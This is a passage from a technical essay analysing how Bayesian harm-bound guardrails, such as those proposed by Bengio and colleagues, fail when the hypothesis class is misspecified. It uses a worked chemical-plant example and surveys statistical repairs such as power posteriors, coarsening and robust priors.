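The bracketed term is the amount by which the closest hypothesis understates the harm. The theorem does not bound this amount, because KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the observations, and the action may never have appeared in them.

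Even the claim that $h^\circ$ ends up with the largest weight needs a new proof. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, point out that Doob's argument establishes convergence for data from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, so it doesn't apply to data from a process outside the class. For a finite class, the law of large numbers can replace Doob's argument. In an infinite class, the posterior may never converge, as with the lucky classifiers of Grünwald and Langford, and the bound may then fail to cover even the closest hypothesis. If several hypotheses are exactly tied for closest, the bound covers only whichever has the most weight at the time.

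### Two hypotheses and a routine test

Suppose a chemical plant runs the same test on every batch, and the test is positive half the time. The probability of a positive result is 43 per cent under hypothesis A and 34.5 per cent under hypothesis B. Both hypotheses are false, but A is closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.0099 nats per test against 0.0505 for B. The managers are considering a higher operating temperature, which nobody has tried. The probability that it causes harm is 0.001 under A and 0.40 under B. The true probability is 0.30, and the managers refuse any action whose probability of harm exceeds 0.10.

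With equal priors, the log odds move towards A by an average of 0.0406 nats per test. The table gives the results when exactly half of the tests are positive.

| Tests | Weight of B | Posterior average | Product rule | Plausible set, $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.047 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.0078 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 130 | 0.0051 | 0.0030 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
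| 200 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The posterior average falls below the threshold after about 28 tests. The plausible-set rule drops B after about 113 tests, when the odds against it pass 99 to 1. The product rule keeps B until A's weight is 400 times B's, which takes about 148 tests. From then on, both rules put the probability of harm at 0.001, and the managers approve an action whose true probability of harm is 300 times that.

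Both cautious rules do better than the average, but they only delay the mistake. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.01 to one in a million delays it from about 113 tests to only about 340, because the odds against B grow exponentially. Real data would vary around these figures, but after 400 tests the product rule would act on A in about 99.8 per cent of cases.

The managers in this example are safer with 50 tests than with 500. B's pessimistic prediction for the new temperature was roughly right, but the data ruled B out because it was worse at predicting something else. Bengio and colleagues' simulation can't show this failure because it draws the true reward pattern from the agent's hypothesis class.

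### When the caution survives

The bound still works if the closest hypothesis overstates the harm. If A and B exchanged their harm probabilities, the product rule would settle on 0.40 and the managers would rightly refuse, however many tests they ran. But this depends on luck, because how well a hypothesis predicts the test is unrelated to how pessimistic it is about the temperature. The product rule would also keep B if A gave harm a probability of exactly zero, since A's product would be zero however well it predicted the tests. Raising that probability to one in a million would eventually make the rule switch to A.

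Including harm among the observations gives more dependable protection. Suppose the plant sometimes tries the higher temperature and records whether harm follows. Under A, harm should occur once in a thousand trials, but it occurs in 30 per cent of them. A therefore loses about 1.46 nats per trial on average, while B loses only 0.02. On average, one trial shifts the odds towards B by about as much as 35 routine tests shift them towards A. If more than about 2.7 per cent of all observations are trials of the new temperature, B becomes the closest hypothesis overall, and both rules settle on 0.40.

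However, someone has to take the dangerous action to collect these observations. That may be acceptable if the risk is a spoiled batch, or in a small-scale copy of the plant, but not if the risk is an explosion.

### Close to the truth, but wrong about rare events

If the closest hypothesis is close enough to the truth, it cannot be badly wrong about anything that the observations include. *Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, makes this precise. If $h$ has divergence $D$ from the true distribution, then for any event $E$ that an observation can show,

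$$|\,p^*(E) - h(E)\,| \;\leq\; \sqrt{D/2}$$

A's divergence of 0.0099 gives a limit of 0.07. A's error about the test is also 0.07, so the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal.

A harm probability, however, is conditional on taking an action in a particular situation. Suppose the situation and action occur together in a fraction $s$ of observations. The harm probability is then the fraction of observations in which harm also occurs, divided by $s$. A hypothesis could misjudge each of these fractions by 0.07, so the error in the harm probability is limited only to about $0.14/s$. When $s$ is below 0.14, this limit exceeds 1 and doesn't constrain the error.

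A more careful argument gives a tighter limit. The total divergence is at least $s$ times the divergence between the true and hypothesised harm probabilities in that situation, so Pinsker's inequality limits the error to $\sqrt{D/(2s)}$. With A's divergence, the limit is 0.22 for a situation that arises in one observation in ten and 0.70 for one that arises in one in a hundred. For situations rarer than about one in 200, the limit exceeds 1, so it again places no constraint on the error.

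A small divergence is therefore almost no reassurance about rare catastrophes. A hypothesis could be exactly right except in a situation that arises once in a thousand observations, where it puts the probability of harm at 0.001 instead of 0.30. It would lose only about 0.0015 nats per observation, a seventh of what A loses, and would soon displace a rival that made A's mild error about the test but was right about the harm. Even without conditioning, an error of 0.07 is too large for a decision-maker who wants to keep the risk below one in ten thousand.

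To bring the error below 0.01 in a situation that occurs one time in a thousand, this argument requires a divergence of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ nats. Telling such a hypothesis from the truth would take millions of observations. The decision-maker doesn't know the divergence either. They can estimate from data how much better one hypothesis predicts than another, but the distance from the truth also depends on how unpredictable the true process is, which is hard to estimate in a complicated world. For an action that has never occurred in the data, $s$ is zero and the argument gives no bound on the error.

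### The bound that holds from the start

Bengio and colleagues' other bounds don't wait for the posterior to converge. They rely on the fact that the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight never rises on average, which makes it unlikely that this weight ever falls far below its prior. To see whether the closest hypothesis has the same protection, let $W_t = 1/P(h^\circ \mid D_t)$ and suppose that the observations are independent draws from $p^*$. Bayes' rule gives

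$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid D_t] \;=\; W_t \sum_h P(h \mid D_t)\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p^*}\!\left[\frac{h(z)}{h^\circ(z)}\right]$$

If $h^\circ$ were the truth, its probabilities would cancel against $p^*$ and every expectation on the right would be at most 1. Now nothing cancels. For the argument to work whatever the weights are, every rival $h$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p^*}\!\left[\frac{h(z)}{h^\circ(z)}\right] \leq 1$$

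This is stronger than being closest. Being closest guarantees only that the average *logarithm* of the ratio is at most zero. The average ratio can still exceed 1, because occasional large values raise it more than they raise the average logarithm.

A lemma from Li's doctoral thesis of 1999 shows when the condition holds. *Universal Inference* (2019), a paper on confidence sets that need few assumptions, includes a short heuristic proof. Mix a small amount $\lambda$ of a rival into the closest hypothesis and see how the divergence from the truth changes:

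$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^* \,\|\, (1-\lambda)h^\circ + \lambda h\big)\Big|_{\lambda = 0} \;=\; 1 - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p^*}\!\left[\frac{h(z)}{h^\circ(z)}\right]$$

If the average ratio exceeds 1, the derivative is negative, so some mixture is closer to the truth than $h^\circ$ is. A convex class contains all mixtures of its members, so if it also contains its closest point, no mixture can be closer than $h^\circ$. The average ratio is then at most 1 for every rival, and the class always meets the condition. Li's proof left some details unresolved, and *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (2023) resolves them.

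A and B meet the condition although they don't form a convex class. Both put the rate of positive tests too low, so mixing some of B into A makes the predictions worse, and the average ratio of B to A is 0.976. The sequential guarantee therefore still holds in full. With $\delta = 0.1$ and any $\alpha$ below 0.05, A stays in the plausible set at all times with probability at least 0.9. But A's harm probability is 0.001, so keeping A in the set doesn't ensure that the estimate stays above 0.30. The weak bound is only slightly more useful, since after 200 tests it is about 0.02, a fifteenth of the true probability.

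When the hypotheses lie on either side of the truth, the guarantee can fail even for the closest one. Suppose a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, and the only hypotheses give heads 0.25 and 0.75, with equal priors. The 0.75 hypothesis is slightly closer, but the average ratio of its rival to it is

$$0.51 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.49 \times 3 = 1.64$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem gives a true hypothesis at most a 10 per cent chance of ever falling below a tenth of its prior weight. The 0.75 hypothesis falls below that limit as soon as tails lead heads by three, and the chance of this ever happening is $(0.49/0.51)^3$, or about 89 per cent. The chance that its weight ever falls below a millionth of its prior is still 57 per cent. A plausible-set rule will therefore probably drop the best available hypothesis at some point, even if that hypothesis is the one that implies danger.

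### Restoring the argument with a power

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, partly restore the argument by raising the ratio of the two weights to a power $q$. If

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p^*}\!\left[\left(\frac{h(z)}{h^\circ(z)}\right)^{q}\right] \leq 1$$

then the $q$-th power of the ratio never rises on average, and Ville's inequality applies to it. The chance that the rival's odds against $h^\circ$ ever grow by a factor of $\lambda$ is then at most $\lambda^{-q}$. For the coin, the largest power that works is about 0.036. To bring the chance of failure down to 10 per cent, the decision-maker would have to tolerate a factor of about $3 \times 10^{27}$. The guarantee survives on paper, but any set that generous would contain a great many hypotheses in a rich class.

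Frick and colleagues also allow observations to depend on current beliefs, as happens when people's decisions affect what they see. In one application, people learn about the safety of a new product from one another's choices. They eventually learn how safe it is if everyone understands the situation correctly, but if they even slightly underestimate how willing others are to take risks, they end up confident that the product has the highest possible level of safety, however safe it really is.

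People probably make this mistake because they attribute some of each buyer's boldness to good news about the product, and so read too much into the purchase. As they grow more confident, they rely less on their own information, and their choices reveal less and less of it. Meanwhile, the small misreading keeps pushing beliefs in the same direction. Frick and colleagues contrast this with work by Bohren and Hauser, who find that learning survives small misspecifications when new observations remain informative. A nearly correct class is therefore safe in some settings, but not in general.

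### Confidence sets for the closest hypothesis

Statisticians have looked for sets that contain the hypothesis closest to the truth with a stated probability. The method in *Universal Inference* splits the data in two, fits a pilot hypothesis to one half, and keeps every hypothesis whose likelihood on the other half is at least a chosen fraction of the pilot's. When the class contains the truth, the set contains it with the stated probability. If the class is convex but doesn't contain the truth, Li's lemma gives the same guarantee for the class's closest member.

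*Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2023) shows that the guarantee fails for other classes, using a pair of coin hypotheses almost equally far from the truth. Its alternative method tests whether a hypothesis is at least as close to the truth as the pilot, rather than whether it generated the data. The method averages the log-likelihood ratio over the second half of the data and rejects a hypothesis only if the average exceeds its sampling error by enough. The original method's margin shrinks like $1/n$, which is too fast when every hypothesis is false. The new margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the set covers the closest hypothesis in large samples as long as the log-likelihood ratios aren't too erratic.

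The repaired set handles near-ties better. With the coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the repaired set at the 95 per cent level would typically keep both hypotheses until the second half contained about 6,800 tosses. A pessimistic hypothesis that fits almost as well as its rival would stay in consideration until then.

The repair doesn't help the managers of the chemical plant. At the same level, B would typically drop out after about 53 tests in the second half. The method is designed to find the hypothesis that best predicts the test, and A does predict it better than B, but the managers need a hypothesis that is right about the temperature.

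Rare events also cause trouble. In another of Park and colleagues' examples, the only hypotheses are that an event never happens and that it happens half of the time, but in truth it happens very rarely. The closest hypothesis is one half, because a single occurrence would refute "never", which makes the divergence of "never" infinite. But a sample of ordinary size will almost certainly contain no occurrences, so "never" will look far better. If the true rate is one in ten thousand and the priors are equal, a plausible-set rule with $\alpha = 0.01$ would drop the one-half hypothesis after seven observations without the event. Park and colleagues' repair for near-ties doesn't fix this case, and they recommend measuring closeness in a way that is less sensitive to events to which a hypothesis gives zero probability. A more stable measure would favour "never" here, which is sensible for describing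 the data but doesn't help someone worried about the event.

*Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (Dey, Martin and Williams, 2024) constructs sets that remain valid however often the analyst looks at the data. Its main assumption is the *strong central condition*. For log-likelihoods, this is the same inequality that Frick and colleagues use, required for every rival and for all powers below some limit. The limit is 1 when the model is correct and often lower when it isn't, so the analyst has to weaken the likelihood by the right amount. Like Park and colleagues' sets, these sets target the closest hypothesis, so they have the same limitation.

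### Whether anyone can check the assumption

The guarantee depends on the class containing the truth, so a decision-maker would like to verify that it does. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum note on the work of Bengio and colleagues, objects that this is circular. To confirm that a system's hypotheses include one that is correct in every detail relevant to harm, someone would have to establish that its model of the world is adequate, which a safety guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The note adds that without the assumption that the class contains the truth, there is "no graceful degradation".

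The second claim is slightly overstated. For events that are common in the data, Pinsker's inequality gives an error bound that shrinks as the class improves. The bound gives the least protection in rare situations and for untried actions, which are the main cases a guardrail is meant to handle.

The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because data can show that a class is misspecified but can't confirm that it contains the truth. In the plant, the managers could compare the rate of positive tests with A's prediction of 43 per cent. After 148 tests, when the product rule drops B, the observed rate would typically be only 1.7 standard deviations above that prediction, which many analysts would put down to chance. After 1,000 tests the discrepancy would be about 4.5 standard deviations and hard to ignore, but by then the managers might have been running the plant at the higher temperature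 for a long time.

*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) offers another check. It replaces Bayes' rule with an alternative that lets beliefs settle on a mixture of hypotheses when the mixture is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis. If beliefs fail to settle on a single hypothesis, the class must be misspecified. In the plant, no mixture of A and B predicts the test better than A alone, so this check would presumably not detect the misspecification.

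One reply is that a broad enough class does not need to be checked. If the class contains all computer programs, as Bengio has proposed, the only remaining assumption is that some program gives the true probabilities. Many people would find this general claim about the world easier to accept than a claim about a particular list of models. A program can also compute a mixture of two other programs' predictions, so if there is a closest program, no simple mixture can be closer, and Li's condition holds.

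Even if the class contains the true program, that program may have very little prior weight. Suppose that each extra bit halves a program's prior, and that the true program is 10,000 bits longer than a crude one that predicts the plant's tests as A does and estimates the harm at 0.001. The true program starts about 6,930 nats behind and gains 0.0099 nats per test on average, so it will catch up after roughly 700,000 tests, unless a program of intermediate length overtakes them both first. The product rule would switch to the true program's estimate of 0.30 fewer than 600 tests before that, and a plausible-set rule with $\alpha = 0.01$ would admit the true program at about the same time. Until then, both rules behave as they would if the true program were not in the class.

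A small enough $\alpha$ would keep the true program in the set from the start, but $\alpha$ would have to be below $2^{-10{,}000}$. The set could then also include a vast number of accurate programs with an added clause that predicts disaster.

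## Making the posterior less confident

The managers of the chemical plant lose their cautious hypothesis B because the odds against it grow exponentially with the number of routine tests. One repair keeps the hypothesis class as it is and makes the posterior respond more slowly to the data. The simplest version is the *power posterior*, which raises the likelihood to a power $w$, the learning rate:

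$$P_w(h \mid D) \;\propto\; P(h)\, P(D \mid h)^{w}$$

Setting $w = 1$ gives Bayes' rule, and $w = 0$ leaves the prior unchanged. For values in between, each observation moves the log odds by a fraction $w$ of the amount it would under Bayes' rule. With $w = 0.1$, the product rule keeps B for about 1,480 tests instead of 148, and the plausible-set rule with $\alpha = 0.01$ keeps it for about 1,130 instead of 113. After that, both rules drop B and the managers approve the higher temperature, as before.

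The power posterior does better when two hypotheses are nearly tied. For the earlier coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the largest power that Frick and colleagues' condition allows is $w = 0.036$. With that power, the odds against the better hypothesis have at most a 10 per cent chance of ever growing tenfold.

Lowering the rate also does no damage if one of the hypotheses is true after all. For any $w$ between 0 and 1, Jensen's inequality gives

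$$\frac{P_w(h^* \mid D)}{P(h^*)} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{P(h^* \mid D)}{P(h^*)}\right)^{w}$$

The ratio in brackets stays above $\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the true hypothesis keeps at least a fraction $\delta^w$ of its prior. With $\delta = 0.1$, that fraction is 79 per cent when $w = 0.1$, compared with 10 per cent when $w = 1$.

### Setting the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen set the rate with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate $w$, the analyst goes through the data in order and adds up the expected log-loss of a hypothesis drawn at random from the power posterior so far:

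$$\sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P_w(\cdot \mid D_{i-1})}\big[-\log h(z_i)\big]$$

SafeBayes chooses the $w$ with the smallest total. It scores single draws because, in the regression experiment with easy points, averaging over the posterior gave good predictions even though the individual hypotheses were bad. In one version of that experiment, with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a $w$ of about 0.4 and predicted well, while Bayes' rule overfitted. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried learning $w$ by ordinary Bayesian methods, but this did not lower it nearly enough.

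SafeBayes wouldn't help the managers. It picks a rate far below 1 only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and theirs concentrates quickly on A. Each draw of B instead of A raises the expected loss by 0.0406 nats, so the total loss is smallest when the posterior probability of B shrinks fastest. SafeBayes would therefore typically choose $w = 1$.

Two other methods try to correct the posterior's spread. Syring and Martin proposed coverage calibration in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015). The analyst draws many new data sets from the original one, with replacement, and computes a 95 per cent credible region for each. If fewer than 95 per cent of these regions contain the original estimate, the analyst lowers $w$ and tries again. In the earlier example, where the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 1 but the real value is 3, the correct $w$ is 1/9, which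 triples the interval's width.

Holmes and Walker's *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017) instead sets $w$ so that an observation from the real process changes beliefs as much, on average, as an observation would under Bayes' rule if the closest hypothesis were true. With their information-based measure of this change, $w$ is at least 1/3 in the same example, so the nominal 95 per cent interval contains the real mean at most about 74 per cent of the time.

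In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin (2020) tested these methods and a fourth on simulated data. All four worked well when the misspecification was mild. When the size of the errors in a linear regression depended strongly on one of the variables, only coverage calibration kept the coverage of its intervals near 95 per cent. In a badly misspecified logistic regression, every method failed. Syring and Martin also acknowledge that a single rate can't correct a posterior with the wrong shape. A calibrated posterior is therefore generally too wide in some direction.

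McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that the rate hardly affects predictions once the posterior has concentrated. It can still greatly affect caution. After 1,000 tests at the plant, the posterior average predicts a positive rate of 0.430 with $w = 1$ and 0.429 with $w = 0.1$, but the product rule's harm probability is 0.001 with $w = 1$ and 0.40 with $w = 0.1$. No realistic amount of routine test data would therefore let the managers choose the right rate by comparing predictions.

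Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, reply that held-out data can still be informative when the training sample is small and fixed. They put a prior on the learning rate and update it with the held-out observations. They aim either for good predictions or for a posterior that covers the closest parameter value, and neither aim concerns the harm an untried action could cause.

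In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024), Zafar and Nicholls choose the smallest learning rate at which data simulated from the fitted model still resemble the real data. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, shows that in a standard linear regression with normal errors, unknown variance and a conventional uninformative prior, the result of this check doesn't depend on the data, so the analyst could work out the chosen rate beforehand. That rate is usually the smallest one considered, which makes the result cautious whatever the data. In Le's simulations, the resulting 90 per cent prediction intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection and covered 97 to 99 per cent of outcomes. Le's exact result doesn't extend to informative priors or to the language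 model for which Zafar and Nicholls designed the check.

### Limiting the total weight of evidence

With any fixed rate above zero, enough data will outweigh a pessimistic hypothesis. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, make the rate fall as data accumulate. They suppose that one of the hypotheses generated an ideal data set and that the analyst sees a slightly corrupted copy. Bayes' rule would then mistakenly condition on the two data sets being identical. Their *coarsened posterior* conditions on the ideal data being within some distance $R$ of the observed data, measured by the KL divergence between the frequencies in the two sets. Since the analyst seldom knows $R$, Miller and Dunson give it an exponential prior with mean $1/c$.

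In a large sample, the ideal frequencies are close to those of the hypothesis $h$ that generated them. The probability that $R$ exceeds the distance is then about $e^{-cD}$, where $D$ is the divergence of $h$ from the observed frequencies. Apart from a constant, $D$ is the average log-loss of $h$, so this probability is proportional to the likelihood raised to the power $c/n$. A correction for chance variation in the ideal data changes the exponent to

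$$w_n = \frac{c}{c + n}$$

With this exponent, $n$ observations count as $cn/(c+n)$, which is always less than $c$.

In Miller and Dunson's example of testing whether a coin is fair, the method tolerates small errors but still responds to large ones. They allow for corruption that shifts the frequency of heads by about 0.02, which corresponds to $c = 1{,}250$. If the recorded frequency is 51 per cent, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects a fair coin, while by their formula the coarsened probability that the coin is fair levels off at about 0.96. If the recorded frequency is 56 per cent, the coarsened probability falls to about 0.003.

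For the plant, $c = 100$ limits the average log odds against B to $100 \times 0.0406$, or 4.06. The odds level off near 58 to 1, below the 400 to 1 at which the product rule drops B and the 99 to 1 at which the plausible-set rule does. Both rules therefore keep B and put the probability of harm at 0.40, however many tests the managers run. (After 1,000 tests, there is about a 4 per cent chance that the plausible set has lost B, but B would return.) The posterior average still drops below the refusal threshold after about 38 tests, so coarsening protects the managers only when combined with a cautious rule.

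The table shows when each rule drops B if exactly half of the tests are positive. One row uses a rate that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. Syring and Martin found that this worked well in *Gibbs posterior inference on the minimum clinically important difference* (2015), where they used a loss in place of the likelihood.

| Posterior | Tests counted after $n$ tests | Product rule drops B | Plausible set, $\alpha = 0.01$, drops B |
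|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $n$ | 148 | 113 |
| $w = 0.1$ | $0.1n$ | 1,480 | 1,130 |
| $w = n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{3/4}$ | 780 | 550 |
| Coarsened, $c = 200$ | at most 200 | 560 | 260 |
| Coarsened, $c = 100$ | at most 100 | never | never |

A shrinking rate is therefore not enough by itself. The total weight of evidence must have a limit, and the limit must be low enough. With equal priors, the product rule keeps B permanently if

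$$c\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, B) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, A)\big] \;<\; \log \frac{q_B(a)}{q_A(a)}$$

which here requires $c$ below about 147. The managers can't calculate this limit in advance because it depends on the true distribution. Miller and Dunson's method bases $c$ on the expected size of the corruption. Managers who expected an error of seven percentage points in the positive rate, which is A's actual error, would choose a $c$ of about 100 and be safe. If they expected two points, they would choose 1,250, and the product rule would drop B after about 170 tests.

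Coarsening also can't help if no hypothesis in the class is cautious enough. If B assigned harm a probability of 0.05, keeping B would not prevent the managers from approving an action whose true probability of harm is 0.30.

### False alarms that stay

The same limit can also keep pessimistic hypotheses from being ruled out when they are wrong. Suppose A is right and the true probability of harm at the higher temperature is 0.001. With the ordinary posterior, the managers would approve that temperature after about 148 tests. With coarsening at $c = 100$, no number of routine tests would persuade them. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of their method is a similar problem, that the posterior can be too spread out if the misspecification is milder than expected.

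More informative observations can still refute a false alarm. If harm occurs in only one in a thousand trials of the higher temperature, each trial provides about 0.50 nats of evidence against B on average, compared with 0.04 for a routine test. The product rule would eventually drop B if the managers let such trials make up more than about 4 per cent of all observations.

In a very broad class, the limit may also keep the truth from gaining much weight. In the earlier example, the true program starts 6,930 nats behind a crude rival. With $c = 100$, its expected gain on the rival is at most about 1 nat, so it would never catch up. Coarsening is therefore better suited to a short list of hypotheses with substantial priors than to the class of all programs.

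### Replacing the log-likelihood

*Generalised Bayes* replaces the negative log-likelihood with another loss $\ell(h, D)$, so that a hypothesis's weight is proportional to $P(h)\,e^{-w\,\ell(h, D)}$. Many versions aim to reduce the influence of outliers. A common choice is the $\beta$-loss, which for a single observation is

$$\ell_\beta(h, z) = -\frac{h(z)^{\beta - 1}}{\beta - 1} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{z'} h(z')^{\beta}$$

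As $\beta$ approaches 1, the differences between the hypotheses' losses approach those under the log-loss. When $\beta$ is above 1, a hypothesis's loss is bounded even if something happens to which it assigned almost zero probability.

That is useful when the strange observation is a recording error, but dangerous when it is a real accident. If the plant has some trials of the higher temperature, one harmful trial offsets about twelve safe ones in the comparison between A and B under the log-loss, but only four under the $\beta$-loss with $\beta = 2$. If the true probability of harm were 0.10, the log-loss would favour B in the long run, while the $\beta$-loss would favour A, whose harm probability is a hundred times too low. With routine tests alone, the $\beta$-loss would lead to the same mistake as before, because A is closer than B under this loss too.

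A loss could instead measure harm directly, and Wu and Martin's results give this idea some support. They had used logistic regression to estimate how much a patient's measurements must improve before the patient reports feeling better. After every learning rate failed, they replaced the likelihood with a loss that counts how often a proposed threshold misclassifies patients. Coverage calibration then brought the intervals to 95 per cent coverage, though SafeBayes still made them too narrow.

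In the plant, the corresponding loss would score hypotheses only on records of harm. Routine tests would have no effect, so A and B would keep their equal weights and the product rule would give 0.40. This keeps B for a sensible reason, since nobody has observed anything that bears directly on its warning. But with no trials of the higher temperature, the posterior is the prior, and every false alarm keeps its original weight. The managers would also have to ignore routine tests that might be informative about the danger. Lee and colleagues study a compromise for problems with two data sets, giving one full weight and the other a weight between 0 and 1. But if the routine tests had any fixed positive weight, enough of them would still eliminate B.

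### Posteriors that reward good mixtures

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change what the posterior optimises. Instead of the average log-loss of single hypotheses, the predictively oriented posterior uses the log-loss of their averaged prediction. It is the distribution $Q$ over hypotheses that minimises

$$-\frac{\lambda_n}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}[h(z_i)]\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

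where $P$ is the prior and $\lambda_n$ controls the influence of the data.

This posterior concentrates on a single hypothesis if that hypothesis is true, but several can keep their weight permanently if a mixture predicts better than any one of them. For the earlier coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, with hypotheses that give heads a probability of 0.25 and 0.75, the weights approach 0.30 and 0.70 because that mixture gives heads the correct probability. In a regression experiment where one coefficient was 2 or −2 at random for each observation, this posterior recovered both values, while a generalised Bayes posterior did not.

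This posterior has no simple rule for updating it after each observation and no explicit formula for its weights. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) provides an approximation whose density can be calculated at any point, which should make the posterior easier to use with rules that compare individual hypotheses.

It would still fail in the plant, where no mixture of A and B predicts the tests better than A alone. With $\lambda_n = n$, the product rule would drop B after about 250 tests. The 2025 theorems use a $\lambda_n$ that grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$, which would delay this to about 60,000 tests. Even where a mixture does help, a hypothesis's weight depends on how much it helps predict the observations. A pessimistic hypothesis that has only half a per cent of the weight in the best mixture would fall below a cut-off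 of $\alpha = 0.01$, even if its warning were accurate.

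## Taking the worst case over a set of priors

All these repairs start from a single prior, and a decision-maker often can't justify one in detail. The managers of the chemical plant gave A and B equal priors only because they had no reason to favour either. *Robust Bayesian analysis* starts instead from a *credal set*, here a set of priors. The analyst updates each prior by Bayes' rule, computes the average harm probability under each posterior, and reports the highest. If this maximum is below the threshold for refusal, every prior in the set leads to approval.

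Robust Bayesians usually compute the lowest value as well as the highest, because a narrow range between them shows that the choice of prior matters little. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish this aim from that of conservatism, which is only to check whether the worst value is acceptable.

### Contaminating the prior

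One way to build the set is to distrust a single prior by a stated amount. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study priors of the form

$$\pi = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\, g$$

where $\pi_0$ is the analyst's base prior, $\varepsilon$ is the amount of error they consider possible, and $g$ is a "contamination", which in the simplest version can be any distribution. The idea goes back to Peter Huber's robust statistics, where, as *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) explains, the mixture allows for errors in the assumed distribution of the data.

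There are infinitely many contaminations, but the search for the worst one reduces to a search over single hypotheses. Let $L(h)$ be the likelihood of $h$, $m_0$ the average likelihood under the base prior, and $r_0$ the average harm under the base posterior. The average harm under $\pi$ is then

$$\frac{\sum_h g(h)\,\big[(1-\varepsilon)\, m_0 r_0 + \varepsilon L(h)\, q_h(a)\big]}{\sum_h g(h)\,\big[(1-\varepsilon)\, m_0 + \varepsilon L(h)\big]}$$

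This is a weighted average of the ratios for the individual hypotheses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The worst contamination therefore puts all its probability on one hypothesis. Dividing by $m_0$ gives the highest average harm:

$$\max_h \; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\, r_0 + \varepsilon R(h)\, q_h(a)}{(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon R(h)}, \qquad R(h) = \frac{L(h)}{m_0}$$

For a hypothesis in the class, $R(h)$ is the ratio of posterior to prior used in the confidence sequences. The table gives the results for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, equal base priors, and the same $r_0 = 0.051$ as before.

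| Hypothesis that receives the contamination | $R(h)$ | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 0.042 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.057 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.057 |
| A new one that fits as well as A and predicts certain harm | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| A new one that fits a hundred times better than A and predicts certain harm | 270 | 0.97 |

Moving prior weight to B raises the average slightly more than moving it to C, because B fits the data better, although C is more pessimistic. Within the class, contamination therefore raises the average only from 0.051 to 0.057. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) gives formulas for the same calculation on posterior weights. With these formulas, C's weight is between 0.015 and 0.026.

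Even this small change can alter the answer of a rule that selects one hypothesis. When $\varepsilon$ is slightly above 0.1, the set contains a prior under which the product rule selects C instead of B, which changes its answer from 0.30 to 0.90.

Berger and Berliner focus more on choosing one good prior from the set, the one under which the data were most probable. In the example, that prior puts the contamination on A and lowers the average harm to 0.042, so choosing a prior for its fit makes the decision-maker less cautious.

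### Inside and outside the class

Varying the prior within the class does little to address misspecification. In the plant, contamination with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises B's prior from 0.50 to at most 0.55. The managers still approve the higher temperature, but slightly later. The posterior average falls below the threshold for refusal after about 33 tests instead of 28, and the product rule drops B after about 153 instead of 148.

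Agreement among the priors can be misleading. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider an analyst who assumes some quantity has a normal distribution. With enough data, the posterior settles on the true mean and standard deviation under any prior that doesn't rule them out. The analyst then calculates, whichever of these priors they started with, that the probability of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean is about two in a billion. But under another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, that probability can be 1 in 36, about 14 million times as high. Owhadi and colleagues concede that data would soon expose such an extreme distribution. One that looks normal in the middle and has moderately fatter tails could be much harder to detect.

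Letting the contamination fall on hypotheses outside the class has the opposite problem. Suppose someone looks at the results of 100 routine tests and writes a hypothesis under which exactly those results were certain and the next action will be a disaster. This hypothesis fits the results more than $10^{30}$ times better than A does, so even with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the highest average harm is practically 1. Someone could write a similar hypothesis to make any action look this harmful, including leaving the temperature alone.

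Berger and Berliner also consider narrower sets, such as those in which the contaminated prior must have a single peak. This restriction excludes isolated spikes, but it requires a parameter with a natural order. It also doesn't add any hypotheses that the model class lacks.

### Brittleness

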